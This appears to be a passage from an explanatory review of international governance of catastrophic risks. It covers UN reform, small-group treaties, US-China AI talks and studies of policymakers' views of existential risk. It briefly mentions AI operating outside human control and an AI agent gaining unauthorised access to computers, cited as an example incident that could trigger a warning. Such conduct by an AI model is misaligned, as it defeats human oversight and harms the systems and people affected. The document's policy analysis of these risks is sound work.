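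A UN assessment could also draw on a wider range of people than the research field, which is concentrated in the United States and Britain. The UN's 2025 report on global risks drew on the views of 1,100 people in 136 countries, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Humanity is ‘risking catastrophe’* (2025). A survey of opinion cannot replace a review of the evidence, but this one suggests that the UN can reach experts whom an institute in Oxford or Cambridge might not. Officials may also find a report more credible if people from their own region helped write it.

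Rhodes and Kemp recommend that the UN build up its capacity for both foresight and oversight of global catastrophic risks. Oversight goes further than foresight because it involves checking whether existing institutions are doing enough.

Rule-making is the most ambitious role. In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies* (2013), Grant Wilson reviewed how far international law could regulate bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He found that none fitted neatly within existing regimes, so countries were largely free to develop them without safeguards against catastrophe. He therefore proposed a new international regulatory regime to prevent unlikely but extreme disasters.

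*The Public International Law Perspective on Evaluating Existential Risks*, a 2018 conference talk from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested that existing law had more to offer. It identified ways of assessing risk in environmental law, the law of the sea, the laws of war and human rights law. It acknowledged many gaps, but argued that international law should still be a basis for governing these risks.

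People who want the UN to regulate AI disagree about how. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, opposes a single global agency. He thinks AI raises too many different problems for one organisation, and that member states have conflicting priorities and political values. He wants existing UN agencies to start their own AI programmes instead. An agency that already sets standards for aircraft, for instance, is better placed than a new AI body to judge a system that flies them.

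This approach suits ordinary uses of AI better than catastrophic ones. Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 that UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications had begun work on AI, but that none of this work covered cyberwar, autonomous weapons or the development of AI that could match people across most tasks. A danger from a highly capable general system does not clearly fall to an aviation or shipping agency, so Nabil's plan could reproduce internationally the problem of a risk that no department is responsible for.

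Some rules are also much easier to enforce than others. As of 2019, the treaty against chemical weapons had an organisation of around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million, and its inspectors checked whether states complied. The treaty against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no system of inspection, because negotiations to create one had failed in the early 2000s. Both treaties are open to all states, so their strength depended on whether states gave them the means to check compliance, not on universality.

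The UN's universal membership is a stronger argument for having it assess risks than for having it make rules. Broad participation makes a report more representative and harder for any region to dismiss, and the report can be useful even if a few powerful governments dislike it. Rules depend more on the consent of particular states. If three countries have the technology to cause a catastrophe, an agreement among the other 190 does little to prevent it, though it may put pressure on the three.

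### Reforming the organisation first

Many supporters concede that the present UN is not ready to lead. An article from the World Economic Forum's *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2018) calls the UN "in many ways poorly placed" to govern AI and warns that large companies and powerful states may see little value in a multilateral approach. The article recommends that the UN build open networks for collaboration, a much smaller task than regulating AI.

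Others want broader reform. UNA-UK's *Dealing with the risk gap*, from a British association that supports the UN, argues that countries have come to depend on one another faster than their shared institutions have developed. *Saving the Planet*, a paper on environmental governance, credits the UN with the Paris Agreement on climate change but criticises fragmentation, poor coordination and the failure to implement agreements. The paper still argues that the UN should have a central role, provided its structure is reformed. The Global Governance Forum's *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks in the 21st Century* also points to reforms that would make the UN better at identifying and addressing global risks.

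This condition weakens the claim that the UN offers a ready-made foundation. Modest reforms, such as a new office or an expert panel, need only a General Assembly vote and funding. Changing the Charter requires approval from two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the states with the most to lose from a stronger UN can block an amendment.

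## The view that other venues would govern these risks better

Critics of the United Nations would rather have the governments that can cause or prevent a catastrophe deal with one another directly, and leave some of the work to scientists, funders and companies. They see little point in waiting for a stronger UN Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to approve. Two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI companies.

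### One objector can be enough

The veto has already kept the Security Council from acting on two catastrophic hazards. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the security risks of climate change that twelve of the fifteen members supported. In April 2024, it vetoed a draft, supported by thirteen members, that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit.

Russia would still have objected in another venue. A government that vetoes a resolution can also refuse to sign a treaty, so the veto partly reflects power that the five permanent members would have anyway. The veto does the most harm when the other members could achieve something without the objector. Outside the Council, thirteen willing governments can make a binding agreement among themselves, which the objector can refuse to join but cannot block.

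Many UN negotiations also run on consensus, which gives every participant something close to a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, last negotiated a treaty, a ban on nuclear tests, in 1996. India blocked the draft, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The vote could not bind states that objected, and the ban has still not taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

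Consensus becomes harder to reach as the number of governments grows. Suppose each has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. Five governments would all accept it about 95 per cent of the time, and 193 about 14 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the gap is probably smaller, but negotiators often weaken a text until the last objector accepts it.

### Mandates, money and speed

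UN bodies cannot enlarge their own tasks. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, has hosted yearly meetings on AI since 2017, but Rhodes and Kemp note that efforts to widen its role in governing the internet have met resistance. At a UN conference in 2012, supporters proposed an ombudsman for future generations under the Secretary-General, but the proposal failed. The Secretary-General reviewed the needs of future generations in a nonbinding report the next year.

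Governments can also leave a body short of money after approving its mandate. The UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental treaties, but Rhodes and Kemp judge that it has too few resources to do this well. Large contributors have particular leverage over the UN's central budget. A state risks losing its vote only once it is two years behind on its contributions, so the United States, whose share is 22 per cent, could withhold nearly 44 per cent of a year's budget before reaching that point.

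Several agencies often work on the same problem and compete for the same donors. At least six treaties and commissions set targets relevant to nitrogen pollution, and Rhodes and Kemp think this overlap has hindered progress. Several agencies were also working on AI by 2019. Their heads had arranged for a common strategy, but it was unclear whether they could make it work. Overlap also lets a government take a question to whichever body is most likely to give the answer it wants.

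The last complaint is that the UN is too slow. States negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it took effect in 1994. AI companies release new models every few months. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* describes a widening gap between how fast global risks change and institutions' capacity to respond. Yet the UN can act quickly when the main governments want a result. In 1985 they agreed on a general treaty to protect the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

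### What the existing rules cover

The best evidence on how these weaknesses add up is *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*. Rhodes and Kemp defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill at least 10 per cent of humanity. They mapped the governance arrangements for eight hazards and for inequality and ecological collapse, two "drivers" that make societies more vulnerable. They chose these drivers from a list of factors that contributed to the collapse of past civilisations.

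For each one, they mapped the "regime complex", meaning all the institutions that deal with the same international issue. They looked beyond treaties and UN agencies to agreements between two states, networks of experts, campaign groups and companies, because these do most of the governing for some hazards. They then judged what the arrangements covered and left out. The table summarises the results as of 2019.

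| Hazard or driver | What exists | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | many treaties, inspections, monitoring of tests | preparation for the aftermath |
| Climate change | UN treaties, funds, regular scientific assessments | extreme warming, tipping points, fossil fuel extraction |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | two weapons treaties, three international health and food bodies | inspections for biological weapons, national capacity to contain outbreaks |
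| Asteroids | detection, tracking, research on deflection | preparation for an impact |
| Supervolcanoes | scientific networks that share observations | no body with a mandate, no standard alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering | a ban on hostile use, a non-binding restriction | binding rules for research and civilian use |
| Catastrophic uses of AI | voluntary principles, safety work by experts and firms | cyberwar, autonomous weapons, human-level AI |
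| Unknown risks | scattered foresight exercises | a way to combine their results |
| Ecological collapse | effective rules on ozone, weaker ones on biodiversity | nitrogen, phosphorus, aerosols, fresh water |
| Inequality | cooperation against tax evasion | almost everything else |

In their abstract, Rhodes and Kemp identify three clusters of dedicated rules, which cover nuclear war, climate change, and pandemics together with biological and chemical weapons. They say all other areas have more gaps than effective policy. That seems harsh on asteroids, since in the chapter they rate the technical work on detection and deflection as reasonably good.

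Hazards with many rules were still dangerous. Nuclear treaties had reduced arsenals, but not far enough to rule out a nuclear winter. The Paris Agreement seemed unlikely to hold warming to 2°C. A 2019 index of health security found no country fully prepared for a pandemic.

Like coverage, membership was uneven. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision that could be read as a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering. The decision is not binding, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, is not a party to the convention. Rhodes and Kemp concluded that governance was fragmented both within and across hazards.

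Critics can cite this as evidence that the UN performs poorly, but it doesn't show that other venues would do better. Some of the fragmentation comes from small groups of states. NATO members endorsed a manual on how international law applies to cyberwar, while the six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include Russia and China, adopted their own agreement on information security. The manual is only advice, the agreement failed to win enough support in the General Assembly, and neither governed a conflict between the two rival groups.

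Rhodes and Kemp themselves suggest that a UN-wide coordinating body could be useful where action on one risk might worsen another. They also propose research on "tail risk treaties", under which states would rapidly step up action once agreed warning signs appeared. Governments would settle their response in advance rather than start negotiating after, say, an ice sheet had begun to collapse. Such a treaty could reduce delay in any venue, but the parties would have to agree on the warning signs and not dispute them later.

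### Risks that behave as networks

Fisher and Sandberg (2022) make a more theoretical argument against the present system in *A Safe Governance Space for Humanity*. They set a lower threshold than Rhodes and Kemp, counting a risk as serious if it would probably harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars. They examine conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for governing such risks successfully.

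They begin from the idea that each risk is a complex adaptive network, a set of connected parts that keep adjusting to one another. Together the risks form a larger network, and so do the societies that try to govern them. A small change in one part of such a network can spread and grow, and the whole network can change suddenly and unpredictably. For example, a volcanic eruption might reduce harvests by an amount the world could survive. If governments then ban food exports to protect their own citizens, prices rise, more governments impose bans, and countries that import most of their food face famine even though enough food exists.

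Governance has to take account of this behaviour. An agency that watches only volcanoes, or only food prices, could notice the danger late, and a body that needs months to reach consensus could respond after the worst damage. These problems are serious for the UN as it is now, and at least as serious for a club of nuclear powers, which might manage its own hazard well but have no part in food policy. If anything, Fisher and Sandberg's account of risk supports using several venues that exchange information and can act separately. An institution with a broad membership would be well placed to spot connections between them.

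Such connections are already a concern in security. The Global Governance Forum warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks could interfere with old nuclear command systems and make accidental escalation more likely. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Conclusion* to its 2026 risk report gives a slower example, the possible collapse of the AMOC, the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. The foundation finds nothing in place to govern such a tipping point, and blames weak accountability and poor coordination across most of the risks it covers.

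### Small groups and separate treaties

In a small-group venue, fewer governments have to agree, and each may be large enough to gain from acting even if most of the benefit goes to others. Nuclear arms control is the best example. Decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow account for most of the fall in the world's stockpile, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, and no General Assembly vote has had a comparable effect.

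But an agreement between two governments depends on both continuing to want it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. That November, President Trump met Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping together for the first time. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on nuclear weapons they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce the risks. Larger groups such as the G7 and G20 meet regularly whatever the state of relations, but their statements on climate change have been non-binding political declarations.

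States can also write a treaty outside the UN and invite others to join. Governments that had tired of consensus talks on landmines did this in 1997. They wrote a complete ban in about a year, and more than 160 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 five European states near Russia began to withdraw. Willing states can agree on strict rules quickly when reluctant states are absent, but the reluctant states may be the ones that matter most for controlling a catastrophic hazard.

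The Montreal Protocol, a UN treaty, contains a partial remedy that a separate treaty could copy. Its members restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances with states that stay out. Rhodes and Kemp attribute much of the treaty's success to these restrictions. In the earlier example of ten equal states, contributing left each state $0.7 billion worse off, whatever the others did. If staying out cost a state more than $0.7 billion in lost trade, joining would become the better choice.

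This works only if the members control something that outsiders need. For AI that might be advanced chips, since a few firms in a few countries make nearly all of them. There is no obvious equivalent for nuclear weapons, because nuclear-armed states already have the materials and skills.

### Single states, scientists and companies

Some protection doesn't require an international agreement. One government can immediately start searching for asteroids, stockpiling food or regulating its own laboratories. But its interest may not last, and Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen to work on asteroids if a major partner withdrew. Acting alone can also be dangerous, as in solar geoengineering, where one government could change the climate for everyone.

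Scientists and funders can set standards without waiting for governments. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants, so researchers who broke them could lose funding. Companies that took no federal money did not have to comply, but many did.

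Volcanology shows both the value and the limits of a purely scientific arrangement. Rhodes and Kemp describe an organisation that links 80 observatories in 33 countries, and a shared database that could help predict eruptions. Contributors may keep new data to themselves for two years, which suits scientists who want to publish first but not an early-warning system. A network of observatories also cannot order an evacuation or move grain. Expert groups may depend on one donor, and their qualification requirements can exclude people from poorer countries.

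Companies know the most about new technology and can change their practices fastest, and some policymakers interviewed by researchers favoured leaving more to groups outside government. But in a 2017 survey of 45 projects that aimed at human-level AI, only 15 were directly involved in safety research. By 2019, companies and experts had also published many sets of AI principles, but most were vague and none had prevailed. The UN has its own voluntary scheme for companies, the Global Compact, which had over 9,500 members promising to respect principles on human rights and the environment. Rhodes and Kemp suggest extending this model to catastrophic risks. However, such promises would influence careful firms most, and a single careless firm might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

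### An AI agreement among leading powers

Support for a small-group venue is now strongest for AI, because so few companies and countries can build the most advanced systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a likely cause of human extinction, published one of the most detailed proposals in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system. Members would also prohibit research that made superintelligence easier to build or violations harder to detect. Because they would not trust one another, members would track specialised chips and check what the chips were used for.

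The plan has a clear technical basis because training an advanced system takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Its proposers concede that better training methods could undermine it and that governments lack the will to adopt it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on trust. They argue that any state close to dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects, and that fear of sabotage could restrain every state, much as nuclear deterrence does. This could discourage a race for dominance, but it would not make any AI system safe. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than themselves, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military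 SI*.

Governments have so far agreed on much less. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Chinese one uses the term AI instead of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

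Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

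The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before such a channel could be useful, both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents justify a warning. He suggested, as an example, an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

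A hotline may be unavailable when two governments most need it, because either can close it during a dispute. China suspended an earlier hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

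In November 2026 Trump and Xi also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Bessent added that it would not affect competition between the two countries, and the US government had tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China days earlier. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

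Trump's statements are still some evidence for the small-group view. On 19 November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", though WGCU noted that he gave no details. Trump may accept an arrangement with one rival even though he rejects global rules, but nobody can yet say what this one would restrict. Xi has called for wider cooperation and offered developing countries help with AI, so only the US government clearly prefers a small group.

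### Whether a few powers are enough

Defenders of the UN value its universal membership because small groups of countries exclude most of the people at risk. About a tenth of humanity lives in G7 countries, and about a fifth in the United States and China. Two governments could agree on a level of danger that suits them both, for example by accepting some risk of losing control of AI in return for military or economic advantage.

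They also argue, on practical grounds, that rules that begin in a small group often need a universal body to spread. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves in the 1960s. The General Assembly then endorsed it, nearly every state joined, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to build them. The two countries could not easily have sent their own inspectors into so many states.

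Supporters of small groups can accept all of this and still want the leading powers to agree first. The disagreement is over whether that agreement would be enough to remove the risk, which depends on how many governments or groups could cause the catastrophe. One capable state may be able to deflect an asteroid. Two could rule out the largest nuclear war, but not a regional one between other nuclear states. A pandemic or work on an engineered pathogen can begin in any country, so an agreement among a few governments would leave much of that danger in place.

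AI may move from one end of this range to the other. Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two thirds each year. After five years it would cost about $4 million, which thousands of companies and nearly all governments could afford. In that case, an agreement between the United States and China might control the risk for a few years, and the two countries would have to use that time to bring in everyone else.

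## Whether policymakers find existential risk far-fetched

An agreement between Washington and Beijing and a new office at the United Nations would both depend on officials who take existential risk seriously. Researchers have rarely asked policymakers directly whether they do. When they have asked, they have mostly found people who worried about catastrophes but doubted that their institutions could prevent them. Researchers still often suspect that most officials do not take the danger seriously. If disbelief is the obstacle, persuasion has to come before any reform of incentives or procedures, because ministers will not spend money on a danger they find absurd.

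### Sixteen interviews

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who had policy roles in AI or biotechnology. Nathan and Hyams, politics researchers at the University of Warwick, conducted the interviews between late 2019 and 2020, and each lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Some interviewees were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society groups or companies. The questions covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance deals with them, and what stands in the way of improvement.

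Nathan and Hyams used reflexive thematic analysis, a method of finding patterns in what people say without starting from a hypothesis. They read every transcript, labelled passages with codes, and merged and grouped the codes into broader themes. For example, they placed the code "disaster as motivator" under "reactiveness", which went under "scepticism". The four final themes were scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

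The name of the first theme is misleading out of context. The interviewees were sceptical about existing governance, and dismissal of the risks was not among the four themes. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An AI policy writer was unsure what the response to a large international crisis involving AI would be. In late 2019, months before COVID-19 spread around the world, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had changed its thinking about threats only after September 2001, and feared that the world would do the same with pandemics.

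The realism theme covers power and incentives. The health security official said that if Britain or the United States is producing something that other countries need, its politicians will put their own citizens first, whatever agreements exist. A civil servant at an intergovernmental body thought that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization had little incentive to look at risk, and responded instead to mandates from member states, the day's news and rival agencies that wanted a bigger budget. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next task. Several interviewees also distrusted grand designs, including one who said, "No matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work."

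On the theme of influence, the interviewees were more hopeful about what individuals could do. One interviewee, who tries to influence legislators, had persuaded a senior congressional aide that some aspects of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive so that a significant sum would go to relevant ethics research. The member of Congress the aide worked for did not really care about the subject or understand it, so this small case of uptake did not depend on convincing the politician.

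Under the last theme, interviewees saw promise in codes of conduct, technical standards, research funders and investors. But the director of a non-governmental organisation warned that strict rules in one country may push businesses to another.

Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles and opportunities into three levels, which they took from a study of climate policy.

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
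|---|---|---|
| Individual | no new ones | individual action, support for non-governmental organisations |
| Institutional | short-term incentives, policy language, reform momentum, marginal status of the topic | policy language, reform momentum, institutional reforms |
| Societal | economic competition, strategic competition | none |

Policy language and reform momentum appear on both sides because each can help or hinder. A policy that already has staff and money tends to survive, which protects good arrangements but makes new ones harder to start. Nathan and Hyams put institutional reforms in brackets in their table because the interviewees did not mention bodies such as commissioners for future generations. Boyd and Wilson's preferred remedy is such a body, a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks.

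Personal disbelief would belong in the individual row, where the interviewees added nothing to the obstacles researchers already knew about. The known obstacles include the psychological biases described earlier, so the entry does not rule out that some people find the subject absurd.

The sample also limits what the study can show. Nathan and Hyams began with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then found others through them, and they do not claim that their 16 interviewees represent all policymakers. People who agree to an hour-long interview about the dangers of technology probably don't consider the subject ridiculous. No interviewee represented nuclear weapons policy or volcanology, and finance ministries, which control the money, come up only in an interviewee's example. The national governments in the sample were British and American. All the interviews took place before ChatGPT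 was released, and some before COVID-19.

### The words that officials accept

Some interviewees did expect disbelief from other people. One, who had tried to alert decision-makers to the dangers of human-level AI, said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that officials who work on reducing risk would see it as "too far out". The phrase "tail end risk mitigation" might fit their existing concepts better. The former government researcher hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without being taken for a "doomsday prepper".

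Both of these people took the risks seriously but worried about how others would react. The infectious disease specialists who would not let David Manheim quote them had the same worry. This worry could keep a subject off the agenda even if few officials privately dismissed it, because each might assume that the others did. The interviews cannot show how common this is.

Vocabulary can also cause trouble when nobody doubts the danger. The health security official described a health ministry asking the treasury to fund "preparedness". The treasury wants to know what that means and what return it will get, but the term has no standard definition for budgeting.

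Nathan and Hyams see a trade-off between plain language and the language of catastrophe. Officials already work with terms such as risk assessment and foresight, so plainer language should help where governments have neglected a risk by accident or for lack of time. Other failures come from military competition or elections, and overcoming those probably requires support from voters or political leaders. The language of catastrophe may be more useful there, because it can make the public aware of these dangers as a class. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the evidence on officials consists of a few remarks, and the study did not interview the public.

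*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on communicating AI risk, gives nearly the opposite advice about the public. It recommends mobilising people through harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. The extinction experiments described earlier tested wording only on the public.

The best evidence on how legislators react to blunt language comes from a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes meetings with British parliamentarians from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

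García Martínez asked parliamentarians to support a public statement that mentions extinction. People had warned the organisation that no lawmaker would sign anything worded so strongly, but one in three did. She found that it mattered who made the claim. When an unknown adviser says that AI could cause extinction, the listener asks how. She therefore began with a 2023 statement by AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies, and let the parliamentarian read the list of names. She did not compare the two openings in a controlled way, so her account shows only that the word "extinction" does not rule out support when well-known people have used it first.

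Ignorance was more common than disbelief. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and many aides said they had no time to read about AI. But one aide thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others may have kept their disbelief to themselves, since parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a briefing a waste of time.

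*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, co-written by lgonza, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, about 9 per cent of all British parliamentarians. Roughly half of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, who acknowledge the conflict of interest.

A signature is weaker evidence of belief in the risk than it seems. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A legislator can agree that they said this without having any view on how likely extinction is. The statement also calls on the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems, which many people would support for other reasons.

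### What national security officials and members of Congress think

The most detailed recent figures come from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The think tank sent 350 invitations and received 111 complete responses. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired two- and three-star generals, which is close to what the interviewee who feared looking like a doomsday prepper had hoped for.

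Few respondents treated the subject as fantasy. Twenty-six per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The most common answers were between 1 and 5 per cent. The median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

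Most put the probability of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent. That could mean zero, but it could also mean a risk worth taking seriously. A probability of 0.5 per cent over 50 years, for example, is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If extinction would cost $600 trillion, Posner's deliberately low figure, removing that risk would be worth about $60 billion a year.

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents would accept less than 1 per cent, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a figure. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both this question and the one about catastrophe before 2050. Of these, 45 per cent put the actual risk in a higher band than the risk they considered acceptable, and another 16 per cent put both in the same band. Together, these two groups make up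 61 per cent of the 56, or about 34 people. That is fewer than a third of everyone who took part, although the report's foreword describes them as a majority of respondents.

Like the Warwick interviews, the survey recruited through professional networks and referrals, so it probably attracted people who already considered AI important. About 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States. The survey also ended just as a series of serious AI incidents was becoming public. It cannot show what a typical official thinks in the United States, let alone elsewhere.

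Even so, the respondents' complaints resemble those of the Warwick interviewees. Respondents named slow response as the largest gap in defenses against threats from AI, ahead of legal frameworks and coordination with companies. In written answers, several said that no framework exists for acting on a warning sign once someone has identified it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found broad support for safeguards but little confidence that institutions could deliver them. A minority rejected the premise, arguing that human-level AI and superintelligence are unhelpful concepts that companies use to attract investment.

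Elected politicians had said less. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal online review, used one AI model to collect every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Around 20 members appeared to take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people across most tasks. The scores are rough, and a commenter pointed out that politicians can express concern in public and then vote against every bill on the subject.

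Of the 21 members the review lists as taking such AI seriously, seven were only or mainly concerned about losing a race with China. They accepted that AI could become extremely powerful and concluded that the United States should develop it first. Persuading more politicians that the technology is powerful could therefore increase support for faster development as well as for restraint.

### What engagement achieved

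Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has worked more quietly than ControlAI. Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, describe six of its attempts to reach policymakers:

- written evidence on AI for the House of Lords
- a parliamentary bill on future generations
- advice to intergovernmental organisations on foresight
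- the all-party group on future generations that began in 2018
- expert advice to the Cabinet Office
- a workshop and report for the states in the Biological Weapons Convention

The guide dates from July 2021 and draws on the experience of the centre's researchers, according to *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, a later book chapter by Rios-Rojas, Richards and colleagues based on the guide. For each case, the guide sets out the steps and skills needed. To advise the Cabinet Office, for instance, the researchers worked with an organisation that connects academics to government, gathered evidence for each recommendation and followed a script in the meeting. For the Biological Weapons Convention, they first asked an expert on the process what they could realistically achieve, then brought the interested parties together for five-minute presentations.

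The results are harder to judge. The all-party group and the bill plainly owed something to the centre, but neither is in itself a change in policy. Rios Rojas and colleagues also list contributions to a Lords report on AI, a Cabinet Office assessment of emerging threats, a research agenda for the Sendai Framework and foresight work at the World Health Organization, but they do not show what these documents would have contained without the centre's advice. They do tell researchers to ask that question, and they acknowledge that policymakers sometimes never use the advice and that credit is difficult to trace. They also take a generous view of policy impact, counting a researcher's new skills as a sign of it.

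Much of the guide's practical advice is about timing, avoiding jargon, saying clearly when a number is only an estimate, and showing politicians that a recommendation will not lose them votes. This suggests that the centre's researchers, like the Warwick interviewees, met obstacles other than disbelief.

Four of the six cases involved British institutions, so the lessons may not transfer well to other countries. In February 2023 the centre published a report on this wider problem by an international group of eleven authors, *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023). The report treats catastrophic risk as a challenge of governing across regions and cultures, and looks to the link between science and policy for a solution. On this view, the difficulty lies more in the institutions that connect researchers with governments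 than in the beliefs of individual officials.

ControlAI's results are easier to count, but they also stop short of changing the law. In March 2026 a cross-party group of British legislators tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. As of early May, the Commons had not considered it. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits the organisation's work with a series of parliamentary hearings in Canada. Neither a hearing nor a tabled amendment is uptake yet, though each shows that legislators have mentioned a danger and perhaps understood it.

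Most of the people ControlAI persuaded were also not the people who make AI policy. The assessment by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI's access with the industry's from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Official records show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the figures do not show what the companies asked for. Still, the signatures of 125 legislators do not necessarily mean that ministers have heard the same case.

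### Belief without decisive action

Climate change is the clearest evidence that policymakers can believe in a problem without acting decisively on it. Nathan and Hyams note that policymakers have long and widely accepted that climate change is a problem, so the useful question is why they do not act decisively. One study they cite, of senior decision-makers, found that even well-intentioned people struggle to change much while keeping their positions. Another, of French local authorities, identified several barriers, including shortages of money and skills, low awareness, regulatory requirements and the priority given to climate. A third found that governments leaned towards voluntary forms of coordination.

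However, acceptance of climate risk was never complete. An online survey of 851 people in the policy community, published in 2004, found that attitudes to climate risk varied widely. Governments have also done a good deal about climate change, though less than their own targets require. The case shows that policymakers can believe in a risk without acting decisively on it, but belief may still be necessary for decisive action.

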